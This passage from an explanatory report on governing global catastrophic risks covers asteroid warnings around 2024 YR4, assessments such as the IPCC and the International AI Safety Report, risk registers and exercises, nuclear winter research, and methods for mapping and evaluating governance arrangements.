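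Astronomers had no agreed procedure for issuing warnings in December 2004, when the asteroid Apophis briefly had a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth. They gained one when the groups adopted these thresholds and the UN committee accepted a route for the warnings. The network must now issue a warning once an asteroid passes the threshold, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs forwards it to every member state. In *Legal Aspects of Planetary Defence*, Marboe, Steinkogler and Soucek (2021) find legal grounds for a duty to inform others, drawing on several international texts, including the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

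The procedure imposes duties only on the people who send the warning, not on the governments that receive it. The Outer Space Institute describes the mission planning group as an advisory body outside the UN with no founding treaty. Its members make non-binding decisions by consensus, and states decide for themselves whether to follow its recommendations. The institute thinks this informality suits the task because it lets space agencies from countries that distrust each other work together.

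### What happened with 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. Three centres calculated the odds independently, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) began to prepare a notice only after all three agreed that the asteroid had crossed the threshold, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). On 29 January, IAWN issued its first formal warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the chance at 1.3% and the size at probably 40 to 90 metres. An asteroid at the larger end of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away, which could do serious damage to a city but would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

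The estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% within a week. Such a rise and fall is normal when astronomers refine an orbit. Suppose, for simplicity, they know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, and that the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of it. The chance of a hit is then 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Further observations shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops almost to zero.

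At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN's committee agreed to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in April (IAWN, 2025). On 24 February, IAWN gave the all-clear in its *Final Notification* (2025).

The warning led space agencies to hold a special meeting within two days and astronomers to obtain time on the James Webb Space Telescope, whose observations put the asteroid's size at about 60 metres. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) mentions that a Chinese state agency reportedly advertised for experts to join a new planetary defence team, though the agency may have planned this before the warning.

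The agencies did not start planning a mission. On 31 January, SMPAG noted that its threshold was a chance of impact over 1% and a size over 50 metres. It was unclear whether the asteroid met both criteria, and SMPAG concluded that it was too early for immediate action. Five days later, its members thought it too early to recommend specific missions. *Enabling Planetary Defense* criticises the result as "the activation of a plan to make a plan", without clear responsibility for protective action.

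Waiting was sensible because the odds of an impact were likely to fall, but would have become harder to defend if they had not. From April 2025 the asteroid would have been too faint to observe from the ground until June 2028. If the chance of impact had stayed at 3%, governments would have had to pay for a mission they would probably not need, or wait three years and have four and a half years left to build and launch a spacecraft and reach the asteroid. Deflection also creates a legal problem, because a push that is too weak could move the impact from one country to another. In this case, the places at risk lay along a line from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia. SMPAG has a legal working group that studies liability and related questions, but funding for its coordinator's work ran out in August 2024.

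A second gap concerned the Moon. In 2025 the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon reached about 4%, higher than its chance of hitting the Earth had ever been, but the thresholds apply only to impacts with the Earth. IAWN (2026) decided that impacts elsewhere require no formal alert, although it may notify people at a higher level if astronauts are in danger. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) used Webb observations to calculate that the asteroid will miss the centre of the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres, and they ruled out any impact with the Earth in the next hundred years.

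The episode therefore tested the warning much better than the response. NASA showed in 2022 that a spacecraft can shift an asteroid's orbit, but governments have not yet had to agree to do so in an emergency. The emergency response on the ground is also largely untested. UN disaster specialists told the network that astronomers and emergency services need a common language. The organisers of the next big exercise, in May 2027, want to involve emergency services more fully, and may use a scenario in which the asteroid's chance of impact is above 10%.

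Warnings may also become more frequent. ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) counts 42,832 known near-Earth asteroids, of which about 2,200 have some chance, usually tiny, of hitting the Earth. New telescopes will find many more small asteroids, and de Wit and colleagues expect astronomers to struggle to track them all before they fade. If the public hears of a 1% risk every year or two, governments may pay less attention to each warning.

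### Assessments that governments commission

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 and approve the summary of each of its reports line by line. This takes time and sometimes weakens the wording, but a government cannot as easily dismiss findings that its own delegates accepted.

Records show most of the steps between the request for the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming and a change in British law. The governments that adopted the Paris Agreement invited the IPCC to study this level of warming in 2015. The IPCC reported in October 2018, and the same month British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the country should change its emissions target. The advisers recommended net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made this law in June 2019. Ministers might have tightened the target anyway, since protesters were also pressing them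 to.

The panel's effect on climate risk itself is less clear. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, the year of its first report, though they might have grown faster without the panel's work. Line-by-line approval has not secured every government's support. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN conference from formally welcoming the 1.5°C report, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, argued that the panel had given little focused attention to the most catastrophic outcomes and proposed a special report on them.

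The International AI Safety Report follows a similar model with fewer formalities. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them, but recommends no policies. Governments do not approve the text line by line, which lets the experts work faster. Even so, AI changes so quickly that the experts published two shorter updates before the second edition appeared in February 2026.

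There is little evidence so far that the AI report has changed decisions. It came out just before the Paris summit of February 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States later declined to back the second edition.

Advice to a single government had a clearer effect in California. After Governor Newsom vetoed the stronger AI bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics to advise the state on rules for the most capable models. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Within weeks the sponsor of SB 53 amended his bill to include several of these ideas, and Newsom signed it in September. Unlike the international report, which was written for dozens of governments with no particular decision to make, the California report was written for a governor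 who had to sign or veto the next bill.

### Registers, foresight and exercises

A national risk register is a government's list of the main dangers to the country, usually with an estimate of how likely and how harmful each is. Officials use it to decide what to prepare for. Britain has published one since 2008, based on a confidential assessment. The 2017 edition listed pandemic influenza among the gravest risks but expected an outbreak of some other new disease to kill up to 100 people. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 in the country. The register had influenced Britain's preparations, which included stockpiles of drugs and protective equipment, but these were intended for influenza.

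Boyd and Wilson found other gaps in 2021. The British register covered a nuclear attack but not the nuclear winter that might follow, and mentioned AI only once, in passing, although later editions treat AI as a long-term risk. New Zealand's register reportedly contained 42 risks, but the government kept it secret, so outsiders could not check it. Boyd and Wilson's most serious criticism is that registers may leave out almost all of the risk. For example, a country might face a flood that kills 100 people every ten years and a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million. On average, the flood would kill 10 people a year and the catastrophe 1,000, but a register that excludes very unlikely events would list only the flood.

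In a 2024 RAND assessment, Willis and colleagues studied asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI, and concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. A 2022 law had required the Department of Homeland Security to have these risks assessed. It also requires officials to use the results in a plan for protecting civilians and then test the plan in an exercise. A sound plan and a serious exercise would be better evidence than the assessment itself that officials are acting on the findings.

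Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of new dangers and opportunities. In a 2009 scan, conservation scientists identified microplastic pollution years before it became a major public concern, but this does not show whether anyone acted sooner as a result. In Finland, the government presents a report on the future to parliament in each electoral term, and a permanent parliamentary committee replies. This process makes a response more likely and guarantees the report some attention, but it does not guarantee a change of policy.

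Exercises let officials practise decisions before they have to make them. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic and showed that the country was not ready for one. By June 2020 officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. But the emergency legislation they drafted after the exercise became the basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

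In June 2001, former officials simulated a smallpox attack in the American exercise Dark Winter and ran short of vaccine. That autumn the US government ordered enough vaccine for every American. Supporters sometimes credit the exercise, but the order also followed the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters, which might have prompted it by themselves.

The space agencies' exercises have a more direct influence on the people who take part. Participants had been meeting every week since August 2024 to plan missions against an imaginary asteroid when the warning about 2024 YR4 arrived. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that they agreed to keep their shared data system, to involve the legal coordinator from the beginning next time, and to let the exercises replace much of their formal work plan. They could make these changes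 on their own authority, whereas acting on the lessons of Cygnus required money and staff from ministers with other priorities.

### Did nuclear winter research change policy?

In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a study of the smoke that a large nuclear war would produce. In their main scenario, smoke from burning cities blocked so much sunlight that temperatures inland fell to between −15°C and −25°C. If they were right, a government that used a large arsenal to destroy its enemy could starve its own country, even if nobody fired back.

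Many specialists doubted the result, however. Sagan had announced it in a popular magazine weeks before the scientific paper appeared, and in 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider found considerably milder cooling with a more detailed model. Officials can also accept a finding without changing policy. In its March 1985 reply to Congress, the US Department of Defense accepted that a nuclear winter was possible but argued that the danger supported existing policy, including deterrence and missile defence.

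The evidence of influence is stronger on the Soviet side. Soviet scientists ran their own climate model and reached similar conclusions, so their leaders did not have to rely on American work. In a 2000 interview, Mikhail Gorbachev said that knowledge of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked in about 1986, soon after he took office, and then fell steeply. The climate scientist Alan Robock, who has worked on later models, credits the research with helping to end the arms race.

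A failing economy, an expensive military and, from April 1986, the Chernobyl disaster also influenced Gorbachev. He was speaking many years later, and he may have preferred to remember acting on science rather than because money was short. Records from the time showing that Soviet leaders cited the climate models as a reason for a specific concession would be much stronger evidence. On current evidence, the research probably reinforced a decision that Gorbachev had other reasons to make.

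In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to carry out a new assessment of the effects of nuclear war and report in 2027. Russia, Britain and France voted against it, so three of the governments whose decisions matter most may question its legitimacy.

### What policymakers say about advice

Interviews can reveal influence that isn't recorded in laws or budgets. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in 2019 and 2020 who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international organisations, companies and campaign groups. Most doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe, and several expected serious reform only after a disaster.

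The interviewees gave practical reasons why advice fails. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have no time for anything but the next task. Another described a health ministry that asks the treasury to fund "preparedness". The treasury asks what the word means and what return to expect, and the health officials have no standard answer. A third thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders, and suggested the duller phrase "tail end risk mitigation". In Cash's terms, the advice may be credible but not salient, because the people who receive it cannot use it in a decision they have to make.

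The best example of success came from an interviewee who worked to influence the US Congress. This person persuaded a senior aide that one aspect of catastrophic risk deserved more attention, and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. As a result, the government was to spend a significant sum on related ethics research. According to the interviewee, the aide's member of Congress neither understood the subject nor cared about it. In this account, the advice changed a government decision, but nobody knows whether the research reduced any risk.

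Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people, found partly through trusted contacts, so the sample cannot represent policymakers in general. People whose job is to influence others also have reason to overrate their success. Still, the interviewees' doubts about existing arrangements deserve some weight, since several were criticising systems they worked in.

In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN's digital library for discussions of existential risks. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 concerned nuclear war. Other hazards, and existential risks as a category, were rarely mentioned. They concluded that the UN pays too little attention to dangers such as engineered pathogens and AI. The following year the UN Secretary-General proposed regular reports on global risks, so the subject has become more prominent since.

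However, mentions are a poor measure of action. The UN has discussed nuclear war since its foundation without removing the danger, while its small Office for Outer Space Affairs runs a working alert system for asteroids. A search for "existential risk" would miss most of the WHO's work on pandemics. The study shows which dangers diplomats describe in these terms, but it is weaker evidence of how well they manage them.

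The influence of research that sets priorities for funders may be easier to trace, because a foundation can change its grants without persuading a parliament. The warning about mirror life is the clearest recent example. Several funders refused to pay for the creation of such organisms, and the US government did the same 19 months later. Few strategy papers have had so direct an effect, and this one had unusual advantages. Some of its authors were giving up their own plans, which made them credible, and the request to funders was specific and cost them almost nothing.

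### Is advice a form of governance?

Nathan and Hyams count advisers, companies and campaigners as part of governance because governments increasingly solve problems together with private groups. Their interviews give this choice some support. One interviewee said that outsiders can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened, so the people who first define a problem may shape the outcome more than those who later vote on it. Technical decisions can also involve political ones. When astronomers set the warning threshold at 1%, they decided how many false alarms the world should tolerate to get earlier warnings.

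Advice is arguably an input to governance, rather than governance itself, because the people who give it are not responsible for acting on it. Through Exercise Cygnus, a pandemic simulation in 2016, British scientists and officials told ministers what was wrong, but only ministers could provide the money and staff to fix it. Counting the exercise itself as governance would overstate how well Britain was protected.

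Under the middle view, advice counts as governance only when somebody has to respond to it. The asteroid warning system suggests how to apply this test. Its warning has an agreed trigger, so nobody can withhold it for being inconvenient. The warning goes to named recipients, and at least some of them have an agreed next step. The table compares other kinds of advice in the same way.

| Kind of advice | Who receives it | What has to happen next | Evidence of uptake |
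|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid warning | All UN members and the space agencies | Updates, and a review of possible missions | Agencies met within two days and telescopes followed the asteroid |
| IPCC report | Member governments | Approval of the summary, then discussion in climate talks | Britain's net-zero law, among others |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments that attend AI summits | Nothing | Little so far |
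| British risk register | Government departments and the public | Preparation for the listed risks | Stockpiles and plans, mainly for influenza |
| RAND assessment, 2024 | Homeland Security and Congress | A plan and an exercise, by law | Depends on the quality of both |
| Exercise Cygnus | Ministers and officials | Nothing binding | Eight of 22 recommendations completed by June 2020 |
| Typical strategy paper | Often nobody in particular | Nothing | Rare, with mirror life as an exception |

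On this test, an asteroid warning is part of a governance procedure up to the point where space agencies review their options. Any decision to launch a spacecraft would be a separate act by governments that have not committed to one. A strategy paper with no recipient is only an input. It can become part of a governance procedure if a legislature requests the work and specifies what officials must do with it, as Congress did before RAND began its assessment. If the Department of Homeland Security produces no plan, members of Congress can ask it to explain why it has not followed the law.

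## How existing arrangements are mapped

Nobody keeps an official list of the treaties, pledges, norms, research rules and advisory bodies that deal with global catastrophic risks. A government that wants to know what protects the world from a huge volcanic eruption, for example, first has to find out which arrangements exist, what each does and what is missing. Researchers call this mapping. Their maps are inventories, usually with diagrams of how the entries connect, and careful researchers can produce very different maps of the same risk.

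### How to draw a map

Mapping takes six steps:

1. Choose the hazards and vulnerabilities to cover.
2. Fix a rule for what to include, for example only binding agreements between states.
3. Collect the instruments (treaties, laws, pledges and guidelines) and the bodies that run or use them.
4. Record what each entry does. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, preparedness means getting ready for one, response limits the harm as it unfolds, and recovery restores what people have lost.
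5. Draw the links between entries, such as shared members, shared money or a duty to report.
6. Mark the gaps, where nothing performs a function or what exists is too weak.

How a map sorts risks affects which gaps it shows. Rhodes and Kemp note that a large asteroid, a very large eruption and a nuclear war could all ruin harvests. A map sorted by hazard shows three separate gaps in preparing for famine, while one sorted by vulnerability shows a single gap that one programme on food stocks and emergency crops could help to fill. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead sorts catastrophes by the critical systems they damage, how the harm spreads around the world and why prevention or mitigation fails.

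The rule for what to include can matter even more. A map limited to agreements between states leaves out California's SB 53, although that law binds several of the companies that build the most capable AI models. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) count regulation beyond the nation-state, whether global or regional, which includes the European Union's AI Act but still excludes SB 53.

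Mapping arrangements by function as well as by risk shows where coverage is uneven. Rhodes and Kemp list many agreements meant to prevent nuclear war but very little that would help people prepare for a large one or cope with its effects. The International Atomic Energy Agency's two conventions on nuclear accidents might offer a starting point, but it is unclear whether they could be scaled up to deal with a war.

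### Regime complexes and fragmentation

Researchers who map the links between institutions often find a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same international issue, none of which is in charge. For disease, for example, the World Health Organization deals with human health, the World Organisation for Animal Health with animals, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization with crops and livestock. A virus that jumps from pigs to people concerns all three, so they run a joint early-warning system. If someone released the virus on purpose, the Biological Weapons Convention and the UN Security Council would also become involved. Trade, by contrast, has a single central institution, the World Trade Organization.

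Tallberg and colleagues describe the governance of AI as a regime complex. They suggest sorting its rules by five features: whether a rule covers one use of AI or many, whether authority is centralised, whether the rule is binding, whether it is public or private, and whether it is military or civilian. In 2023 they judged that the rules came mostly from public bodies, were mostly non-binding and had no central institution. They cite a Council of Europe inventory of AI initiatives launched between 2015 and 2021, which lists 166 from international organisations and 154 from national authorities. These totals measure how active the bodies were, but they count a vague recommendation the same as a law with fines.

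Fragmentation is the division of authority, membership and rules among institutions that coordinate poorly. Rhodes and Kemp warn that more bodies mean more duplicated work and more contradictory rules, and that poorer states struggle to take part. If 20 bodies each meet for a week twice a year, attending every meeting takes one diplomat 40 weeks, nearly a full working year. A large country can send a specialist to each meeting, but a small one will miss most of them.

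Contradictory rules can do direct harm. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the WHO, because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Health officials wanted fast sharing, but Indonesia relied on a principle in the Convention on Biological Diversity that countries control their own genetic resources. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a framework for sharing both influenza viruses and vaccines, and the unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement is meant to do the same for other pathogens.

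Overlap also lets governments choose the forum that suits them, which researchers call forum shopping. This can have good results. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could agree only to restrict landmines. Canada and other governments then negotiated a complete ban outside that convention, and more than 120 countries signed it in December 1997.

A well-run treaty can also take on a related problem. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs, because the treaty already had working rules and a fund. Marking every overlap on a map as a defect would hide this advantage.

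### What the 2019 survey found

Rhodes and Kemp wrote the most wide-ranging map of the field for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2019. It was reissued in a 2024 book but still describes arrangements as they stood in 2019. It covers eight hazards, which they took from the foundation's earlier reports and from discussions with colleagues. It also covers two drivers, or underlying conditions that raise the risk. They chose these from a list of factors that may have contributed to the collapse of past civilisations, and left out some, such as growing social complexity, because the theory was too undeveloped.

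The mapping used the broad definition but did not cover every kind of entry equally. It covered agreements between two countries most fully for nuclear war, where such treaties matter most, and expert communities most fully for asteroids and volcanoes. This suits each hazard but makes the hazards harder to compare.

| Risk | Finding in 2019 | Main change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | No binding international rules on human-level AI, and almost none on cyberwarfare or autonomous weapons | Binding laws in the European Union and several US states |
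| Asteroids | Good detection and warning, little preparation for an impact | First formal warning, in 2025 |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Broad coverage, but no inspections for biological weapons and weak national health systems | Pandemic Agreement adopted but not in force |
| Climate change | Many rules and bodies, none for abrupt changes | United States out of the Paris Agreement |
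| Solar geoengineering | No explicit international rules | Bans in a few places, public funding in others |
| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight work | Non-binding UN declaration on future generations |
| Nuclear war | Many agreements on prevention, little on the aftermath | No treaty limits on American and Russian arsenals |
| Very large eruptions | Expert networks, no body in charge | Little sign of change |
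| Inequality (driver) | Vague goals and some exchange of tax information | Talks on a UN tax convention |
| Ecological collapse (driver) | Many treaties, large gaps on nitrogen, phosphorus and fresh water | High-seas treaty in force since January |

The number of agreements listed is a poor measure of how well a risk is covered. For ecological collapse, Rhodes and Kemp cite a database of about 3,750 environmental agreements. Yet no agreement deals with nitrogen pollution as a whole, and related targets are split across six arrangements. The Global Challenges Foundation says governments have met only about a tenth of the hundreds of global environmental and development targets they agreed to.

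Some entries cover a risk only incidentally. ENMOD, a 1976 treaty negotiated after the United States tried to use weather as a weapon in Vietnam, appears on the map for solar geoengineering. But it bans only military or other hostile uses of environmental modification, and its preamble endorses peaceful ones. A government that sprayed particles to cool its own country could say that it was acting in the treaty's spirit.

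The map of disease governance is the fullest and perhaps the most sobering. The WHO alone had more than 800 collaborating centres in 80 countries. Rhodes and Kemp also reported the new Global Health Security Index's warning, only months before COVID-19 appeared, that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic. The warning was right, but the index's ranking was a poor guide to how countries would fare. It placed the United States and Britain first and second, and both later had high death rates.

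Climate governance has a less obvious gap. Rhodes and Kemp found that governments' targets, funds and regular scientific assessments focus on average outcomes. No mechanism would trigger a rapid response if part of the climate system approached a tipping point, a threshold beyond which change becomes abrupt and hard to reverse. Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", in which agreed warning signs would quickly trigger stronger action.

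### What has changed since 2019

The map of AI governance has changed most. In 2019 it included campaigns against "killer robots" and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that held yearly AI summits but had power only over matters such as radio infrastructure. The European and American AI laws and the companies' safety frameworks came later. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can make rules.

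Most of the new rules are meant to prevent catastrophes. No international body can stop a dangerous project, and arrangements for a joint response to a loss of control are limited.

Governance of military AI has changed less. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 without producing a binding agreement, partly because they decide by consensus. Middle powers and small states have held separate summits on responsible military use of AI, and in November 2024 a General Assembly resolution on the subject received 165 votes in favour and two against. Supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough, but they would then risk losing the major military powers, whose weapons matter most.

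Maps go out of date when arrangements disappear. Rhodes and Kemp listed a World Bank facility for pandemic emergencies, which paid out almost $200 million during COVID-19 and closed in 2021. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons has expired. The norm against nuclear testing, which Rhodes and Kemp called strong, now looks less secure.

### The foundation's 2026 report

The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report has a different purpose and a narrower scope than the 2019 map, and does not update it. The report covers five risks: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids. For each, it gives a short overview of existing governance and an essay by a specialist. The contents list of the foundation's earlier report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020), includes separate chapters on pandemics, supervolcanic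 eruptions and AI in general.

The 2026 report has no chapter on pandemics or volcanoes and little on the rules for civilian AI, where most of the new law is, so it is not a complete map of existing arrangements. The lack of a chapter on a risk does not show how well governments manage it.

The 2026 report is more useful on the links between risks. In its essay on weapons, Wilfred Wan observes that diplomats discuss nuclear weapons, cyber operations and outer space in separate forums. Armed forces now use all three together. In June 2025, for example, Ukrainian drones damaged Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Such an attack raises questions about drones, satellites and nuclear deterrence, and no single forum covers all three.

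*A system under stress* (Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, 2026) concludes by contrasting asteroids with a possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. A 1% chance of an asteroid impact triggers an international procedure, but nothing comparable exists for the currents, although the report considers that risk far higher. The comparison is slightly unfair because astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact on a particular day and check them within weeks, whereas scientists disagree about how likely the currents are to collapse and when. Governments could still agree in advance who would assess the warning signs, who would receive the result and what would happen next, but they have not.

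### How to judge a gap

Rhodes and Kemp call their maps representative, not exhaustive, so an arrangement missing from them may still exist. The diagram summarising their conclusions uses larger red icons for more serious gaps, but they give no rule for scoring the gaps. They add that researchers need more information to tell whether and on what basis they can compare different areas. The icons are therefore best read as informed opinion, and one risk having a smaller icon than another is not enough reason to cut spending on it.

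Future surveys could make such judgements easier to check by having two people rate the gaps separately. Suppose each calls 7 of 10 gaps large, and they give the same rating in 8 cases. Two people who each picked 7 at random would agree about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so 80% agreement is less strong than it looks. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) here, or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two raters agree only moderately, so they should discuss the difficult cases and write a clearer rule.

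The treatment of vulnerabilities is also thin. The vulnerabilities mapped include inequality and ecological collapse, which are very broad conditions, and the evidence that inequality causes civilisations to collapse is disputed. More specific weaknesses, such as low food reserves or submarine cables that run close together, are not mapped separately, although governments could do more about these in the next few years than about inequality.

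### Very large eruptions, mapped twice

A supereruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Rhodes and Kemp cite an estimate that one occurs about every 17,000 years, compared with once every several hundred thousand years for globally catastrophic asteroid impacts. Nobody knows how to prevent a supereruption, so protection depends on warning, preparation and relief.

On the narrow definition, the map shows almost no governance of supereruptions. No treaty deals with them. International aviation rules provide for volcanic ash warnings, issued by nine advisory centres, but their purpose is to keep aircraft safe. Some countries have laws on monitoring their own volcanoes, including a 2019 American law that set up a national early-warning system. The map leaves out the Sendai Framework on disasters because it is not binding.

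The broad definition adds several scientific and monitoring arrangements. The International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior brings together scientists from around the world. One of its commissions, the World Organization of Volcano Observatories, links about 80 observatories in 33 countries, and another studies the health effects of eruptions. An institute in Singapore hosts WOVOdat, a shared database of volcanic unrest, and the Smithsonian Institution in Washington runs another programme that collects and shares volcanic data. The US Geological Survey sends experts and equipment to other countries during a crisis. Sensors used to detect nuclear tests may also pick up signs of volcanic unrest.

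| Function | Narrow map | Broad map | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Nothing | Nothing | A method |
| Preparedness | Ash warning rules and some national laws | Observatories, databases and a health network | Monitoring of every dangerous volcano and a common alert scale |
| Response | Ash warnings to aircraft | American crisis team and general disaster relief | Anyone responsible for a global emergency |
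| Recovery | Nothing specific | General aid and development bodies | A plan for several years of poor harvests |

The second map is more useful for someone who wants to know whom to contact, but it still shows no global body with a mandate to manage volcanic risk. If an observatory detects unrest under a large volcano, it raises the alert on its own country's scale, because no international standard exists. Scientists elsewhere offer help, which the government may accept or refuse. If the volcano then erupts and cools the climate, grain-exporting countries decide for themselves whether to keep selling. International trade law allows them to restrict exports temporarily when they face critical food shortages. That rule is binding, but a map of volcano governance would probably leave it out.

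Even the activity on the second map is weaker than the number of entries suggests. Rhodes and Kemp describe the area as neglected and underfunded. WOVOdat allows a two-year delay before new data is released, which suits research but is far too slow for an emergency. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, mentions supereruptions in the overview of its geological hazards programme, but Rhodes and Kemp found no sign that the programme works on them, so the mention is not enough reason to count it as protection.

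### Measuring the links

Network analysis replaces some of this judgement with counting. Researchers treat each treaty, state or organisation as a node and each connection as a link, and calculate properties of the network. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Centrality measures how well connected a node is, most simply by the share of other nodes it is linked to. A cluster is a group of nodes with more links to one another than to the rest.

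Eight nodes from the volcano map can serve as an example: the geophysical union to which the volcanologists' association belongs, the association itself, its observatory organisation, its health network, WOVOdat, the Smithsonian programme, the US Geological Survey and UNESCO's programme. N nodes can have N(N − 1)/2 links, so eight can have 28. Rhodes and Kemp describe four of these. The association is linked to the union, the observatory organisation and the health network, and the observatory organisation is linked to WOVOdat. The density, or share of possible links that are present, is 4/28, about 14%. The association is the most central node because it is linked to three of the other seven, which gives it a centrality score of 3/7, or 0.43. Five nodes form one connected group, and the other three have no links.

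These figures depend heavily on which links the researcher knows about. American observatories also take part in the observatory organisation, and adding that link raises the density to 18% and makes the organisation as central as the association. But neither has authority over any government, so a high centrality score does not show that a body can make anyone act.

Networks of treaties usually have two kinds of node, states and treaties, with a link where a state has joined a treaty. Many researchers simplify this by linking any two states that share a treaty, but this loses information. If the United States, Russia and China signed one arms treaty together, the simplified network would link each state to the other two. It would look the same if each pair had signed a separate treaty, although China could then leave both of its treaties without affecting the one between the United States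 and Russia.

Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019), in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, kept both kinds of node. They studied environmental treaties open for ratification worldwide between 1972 and 2000, and estimated whether one country's ratification made another more or less likely to ratify the same treaty in the following years. Links in which one country's ratification discouraged another's were rare, although economists might expect many countries to free-ride once others have committed themselves, as in the example of 25 countries. These discouraging links were more common between countries on the same continent, and democracies were less likely than other states to discourage others.

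This is mildly good news about cooperation, but Campbell and colleagues make clear that the results show correlation, not causation. One of the strongest discouraging links runs from Kuwait to Tajikistan, which is hard to explain. To explain another, from Qatar to Kuwait, they point to Qatar's departure from the oil exporters' group OPEC in 2019, but that was nearly two decades after their data end. Their model described past ratifications far better than a standard one, scoring 0.70 against 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They claim only that it predicted future ratifications at least as well as the standard model.

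### What leaves no documents

Network studies are biased towards arrangements that leave documents. Campbell and colleagues could build their data because treaty texts and ratification dates are recorded. The nuclear taboo has no such records, so it would not appear in a network of this kind, even if it has prevented a war. A volcanologist's phone call to a colleague abroad before anyone issues an alert would also be missing.

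The bias affects some risks more than others. Environmental diplomacy produces thousands of public texts, so its networks look dense even where little changes in practice. Security officials do much of their work in secret. Rhodes and Kemp could not assess how far intelligence agencies share information about emerging risks, though such sharing might be a vital part of the protection against a biological attack. An empty area on a map of security arrangements is therefore weaker evidence of a gap than one on a map of environmental treaties.

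Interviews can fill in some of what is missing. A researcher could ask each of the 80 observatories which five others it would contact first in a crisis, and draw a link only where two observatories name each other. That would reveal working relationships that appear in no charter, and perhaps some official partnerships that nobody uses. This method would not work with intelligence agencies, whose officers are unlikely to disclose their contacts to a researcher.

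## How the effect of an arrangement is judged

To judge whether an arrangement has made anyone safer, researchers have to compare the world as it is with a world in which the arrangement never existed, which nobody can observe. They can estimate the difference fairly well when a problem produces data every year, as smoking and air pollution do, but they have much less evidence to work with when a catastrophe has never happened.

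### Output, outcome and impact

An arrangement can have effects at three levels. Output is what it produces on paper, such as rules, reports and national laws. Outcome is a change in what people do. Impact is a change in the problem itself, which for a catastrophic risk means the harm becomes less likely or less severe.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. The American guidance on screening DNA orders is an output, but the outcome was poor because nearly all the suppliers in the MIT test still sent fragments of a dangerous virus. Even perfect screening by every supplier would have little impact if attackers could make the same sequences themselves.

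Evaluations often measure only outputs, because these are the easiest to count. The WHO's 2003 tobacco convention commits its members to measures such as tobacco taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. *Impact assessment of the WHO FCTC over its first decade* describes seven global reports that show steady progress in carrying out these measures. The reports are based on what the members themselves told the convention's secretariat, and they can't show how many people smoke less because of the convention.

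### What yearly data make possible

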